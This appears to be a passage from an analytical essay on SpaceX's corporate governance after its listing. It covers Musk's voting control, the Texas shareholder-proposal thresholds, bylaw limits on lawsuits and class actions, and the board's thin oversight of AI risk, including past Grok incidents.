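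Some of those votes come from shares that Musk has yet to earn. SpaceX awarded him about 1.3 billion Class B shares that vest only if the company reaches certain market values and meets a second goal. For most of the shares, that goal is a colony of a million people on Mars, and for the rest it is data centres in space that deliver 100 terawatts of computing power a year. Musk can already vote all of these shares, which account for nearly a fifth of the total votes, though he would have a large majority without them.

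Class B shareholders elect 51 per cent of the board, rounded up to five of the eight directors. All shareholders vote on the other three, but Musk has a majority of those votes too. Under the charter he serves as chairman and chief executive "if willing", and removing him from either post requires a majority of the Class B votes. Unlike OpenAI's board in 2023, SpaceX's board therefore needs Musk's consent to dismiss him as chief executive.

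As a controlled company, SpaceX does not need a majority of independent directors, but its board considers five of its eight directors independent. SpaceX does use the controlled-company exemption for its compensation and nominating committee, where one of the three members, the investor Antonio Gracias, is not among those five.

Musk can also make most shareholder decisions without a meeting, because the charter lets shareholders with enough votes act by signing a written consent. He can call a special meeting alone, while other shareholders generally need half of the shares entitled to vote to call one.

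A shareholder proposal at SpaceX that Musk opposed would win less than 18 per cent of the vote even if every other shareholder supported it. The equivalent figures are about 31 per cent at Meta and 40 per cent at Alphabet. No proposal Musk opposed could reach the 25 per cent that Rule 14a-8 requires for resubmission after a third vote, so SpaceX could eventually exclude the subject.

### The Texas threshold for shareholder proposals

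A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 lets some listed companies set stricter conditions on shareholder proposals than Rule 14a-8 does. A company qualifies if it has its main office in Texas or is listed on an approved Texas exchange, but it must opt in through its governing documents. SpaceX did so in its *Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2026).

Under the Texas Legislature's *Business Organizations Code*, a shareholder or group must meet three conditions to put a proposal to a vote:

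- They must own voting shares worth at least $1 million, or 3 per cent of the company's voting shares.
- They must hold those shares for at least six months before the meeting and until it ends.
- They must solicit the holders of at least 67 per cent of the voting power.

The law exempts nominations of directors and procedural motions. SpaceX's bylaws also let Musk bring business to the annual meeting directly, without meeting these conditions.

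The two ownership tests produce very different results at a company as large as SpaceX. The following table uses the offer price of $135.

| Rule | Minimum holding | Approximate number of shares | Holding period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal, long-term holder | $2,000 | 15 | Three years |
| Federal, short-term holder | $25,000 | 186 | One year |
| Texas, dollar test | $1 million | 7,400 | Six months |
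| Texas, percentage test | $53 billion | 393 million | Six months |

The dollar test requires a stake 40 times the federal minimum for a one-year holder, and the percentage test requires about two million times that minimum. Most pension funds that sponsor proposals could meet the dollar test, but many individuals and small advocacy groups could not. Hardly any investor could meet the percentage test, even as part of a group.

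SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that sponsors of shareholder proposals would need a 3 per cent stake, worth about $53 billion, and did not mention the $1 million alternative. But the bylaws it then adopted apply the Texas law without choosing between the two amounts for proposals. The law firm Haynes Boone, in *Texas adopts additional amendments*, reads the law as requiring the lesser of the two. A Tesla shareholder proposal in PRI's *Amend Article X of the Bylaws at Tesla Motors* also treats either amount as enough.

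As the law and the bylaws are worded, a shareholder with $1 million in shares should therefore qualify. SpaceX could still insist on 3 per cent, and the shareholder would then have to sue to contest it. The board could also try to write the 3 per cent requirement into the bylaws, since the Texas law is subject to a company's governing documents and SpaceX's board can amend the bylaws without a shareholder vote.

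Musk's votes make the seemingly demanding solicitation rule an odd test. A sponsor who solicited every shareholder except Musk would reach less than 18 per cent of the voting power. Soliciting Musk alone would seem to satisfy the rule, even if he refused, because a sponsor only has to ask for his support.

The law also helps sponsors by requiring the company to explain in its proxy statement how shareholders can contact one another to reach the ownership threshold together.

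It is uncertain whether a company can use the Texas law to refuse a proposal that meets the federal minimum. In June 2026 SpaceX reported that nobody had challenged the law in court, but said it expected a challenge eventually. If the SEC repeals Rule 14a-8, sponsors will have no federal minimum to rely on.

These rules have had little time to affect AI proposals at SpaceX. The bylaws treat the 2026 annual meeting as having taken place on 19 June, a week after trading began, so new shareholders' first real opportunity to bring a proposal is the 2027 meeting. A proposal would have almost no chance of passing, but a vote would require the board to respond publicly and would show how many other investors were worried. The ownership threshold could prevent both by keeping the proposal off the ballot.

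### Lawsuits and arbitration

Shareholders can sue on a company's behalf when its directors have harmed it. The lawsuit over contaminated ice cream at Blue Bell Creameries was one such case, and a claim that SpaceX's directors ignored a dangerous AI model would be another. SpaceX's bylaws require anyone bringing such a case to hold 3 per cent of its shares, again about $53 billion, with no $1 million alternative. A federal court has upheld a similar threshold at another Texas company.

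A shareholder who met the threshold would still have to rebut Texas law's presumption that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. The shareholder would also have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law. A failure to monitor AI, like Blue Bell's failure to monitor food safety, might therefore not be enough to win a case against SpaceX's directors unless they also knew that the company was breaking the law.

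Shareholders can also sue over their own losses, for example if a company misled them about the safety of its products. They often sue through a class action, in which one case covers everyone affected. An arbitration clause sends such claims to a private tribunal instead of a court, and usually requires each shareholder to bring a separate case. The SEC long discouraged companies from going public with these clauses, but it stopped opposing them in September 2025.

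SpaceX was the first major company to use the new policy in a listing, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer to implement the SEC's new* (2026). Its bylaws don't send every claim straight to arbitration, however. They set out a sequence:

1. The shareholder must sue in the Texas Business Court, a specialised state court.
2. If a court finally rules that the Business Court cannot hear the claim, the case goes to arbitration in Houston.
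3. If a court finds the arbitration clause unenforceable, the case goes to a federal court in Houston, or to a state court if the federal court lacks jurisdiction.

The second step matters most for claims under the Securities Exchange Act, the main federal law against misleading investors, because Congress gave federal courts exclusive authority over them. SpaceX maintains that the Business Court can hear these claims anyway. If SpaceX is wrong, the claims go to arbitration. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* argues that SpaceX's lawyers designed the clause to work this way and that its main purpose is to prevent class actions.

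The bylaws prohibit class actions at every step, and shareholders give up their right to a jury. An investor who lost $3,000 because of a false statement about Grok would have to bring a separate case, which might cost more than the loss. SpaceX acknowledges this risk in its prospectus.

The arbitration rules are less one-sided than some critics suggest. The bylaws SpaceX adopted in June let a court review an award for legal errors and clearly wrong findings of fact, although a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) called the process "a rigged fight for the shareholders" and objected that it eliminates appeals. The company normally pays the arbitrators, and the tribunal must give written reasons. However, if more than three similar claims arrive within three years, all but the first must wait, and the shareholders involved must share the costs unless they win on every claim.

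Arbitration could also keep evidence from the public. Anyone who challenges an award in court must file the papers under seal as far as the law allows. Much of what is known about OpenAI's board comes from testimony in the public trial of *Musk v. Altman*. A safety dispute at xAI might produce no such public record if it went to arbitration.

### The arguments for and against these terms

SpaceX tells investors that it depends heavily on Musk's leadership and vision, and that his large stake gives him an economic incentive to help the company succeed. The board calls its leadership structure "appropriate at this time" but does not explain why in the prospectus. The usual argument for founder control is that it protects long projects such as settling Mars. That argument does more to justify Musk's voting power than to justify the limits on other people's proposals, since he could defeat any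 proposal he disliked.

Texas lawmakers gave a clearer reason for those limits. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the bill's sponsor thought Rule 14a-8 made it too easy for small shareholders with special interests to use the proxy statement at everyone else's expense. The sponsor's example was proposals calling for reports on environmental and social matters. Most AI proposals have also asked for reports, so the law could easily block them too. Concern about small shareholders justifies a $1 million threshold much better than a $53 billion one.

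In a letter to SpaceX before the listing, the Council of Institutional Investors objected that buyers of Class A shares would have "little or no voice" in governing the company (CII, 2026). The investment manager Bruce Herbert went further, telling Sen, Kerber and McGee of Reuters that the terms close "the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously". He is nearly right about voting, but the other two routes are not completely closed, because shareholders can still bring individual lawsuits and a holder of $1 million in shares may be able to submit a proposal.

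Investors also knew the terms when they bought $75 billion of shares, and could have paid less or stayed away. This is a reasonable response to complaints about their own financial losses, but a much weaker one to concerns about AI risk, because people who never bought shares could also be harmed.

### Who oversees AI risk

SpaceX's prospectus names no committee or director responsible for AI. The full board oversees the company's most significant risks, and managers deal with them day to day. The company planned two committees for the listing, one for audits and legal compliance and the other for pay and board nominations. The board can create more committees at any time.

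AI is too large a part of SpaceX for its board to treat as a sideline. In 2025, it accounted for about 17 per cent of revenue but more than 60 per cent of capital spending. SpaceX also told investors that AI is "rapidly converging toward AGI". Microsoft and Meta have at least assigned AI to a committee in writing.

Two of SpaceX's directors have close links to other AI developers. Luke Nosek sat on DeepMind's board before Google bought it. Donald Harrison is a senior executive at Google, which competes with xAI. His knowledge of the industry could be useful, but managers may hesitate to share sensitive details about a model with someone who works for a rival.

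Grok's behaviour has already raised safety questions for directors. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages on X, including praise for Hitler. Around the start of 2026, users got it to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. Both problems arose before SpaceX bought xAI, so xAI's board was the formal body best placed to deal with them.

It is unclear whether that board discussed either incident or voted on any response. SpaceX's description of how its own board oversees risk doesn't mention Grok or AI, but it is too general to rule out such a discussion. If xAI had remained a benefit corporation, its annual report would have been an obvious place to explain what went wrong and who decided how to respond.
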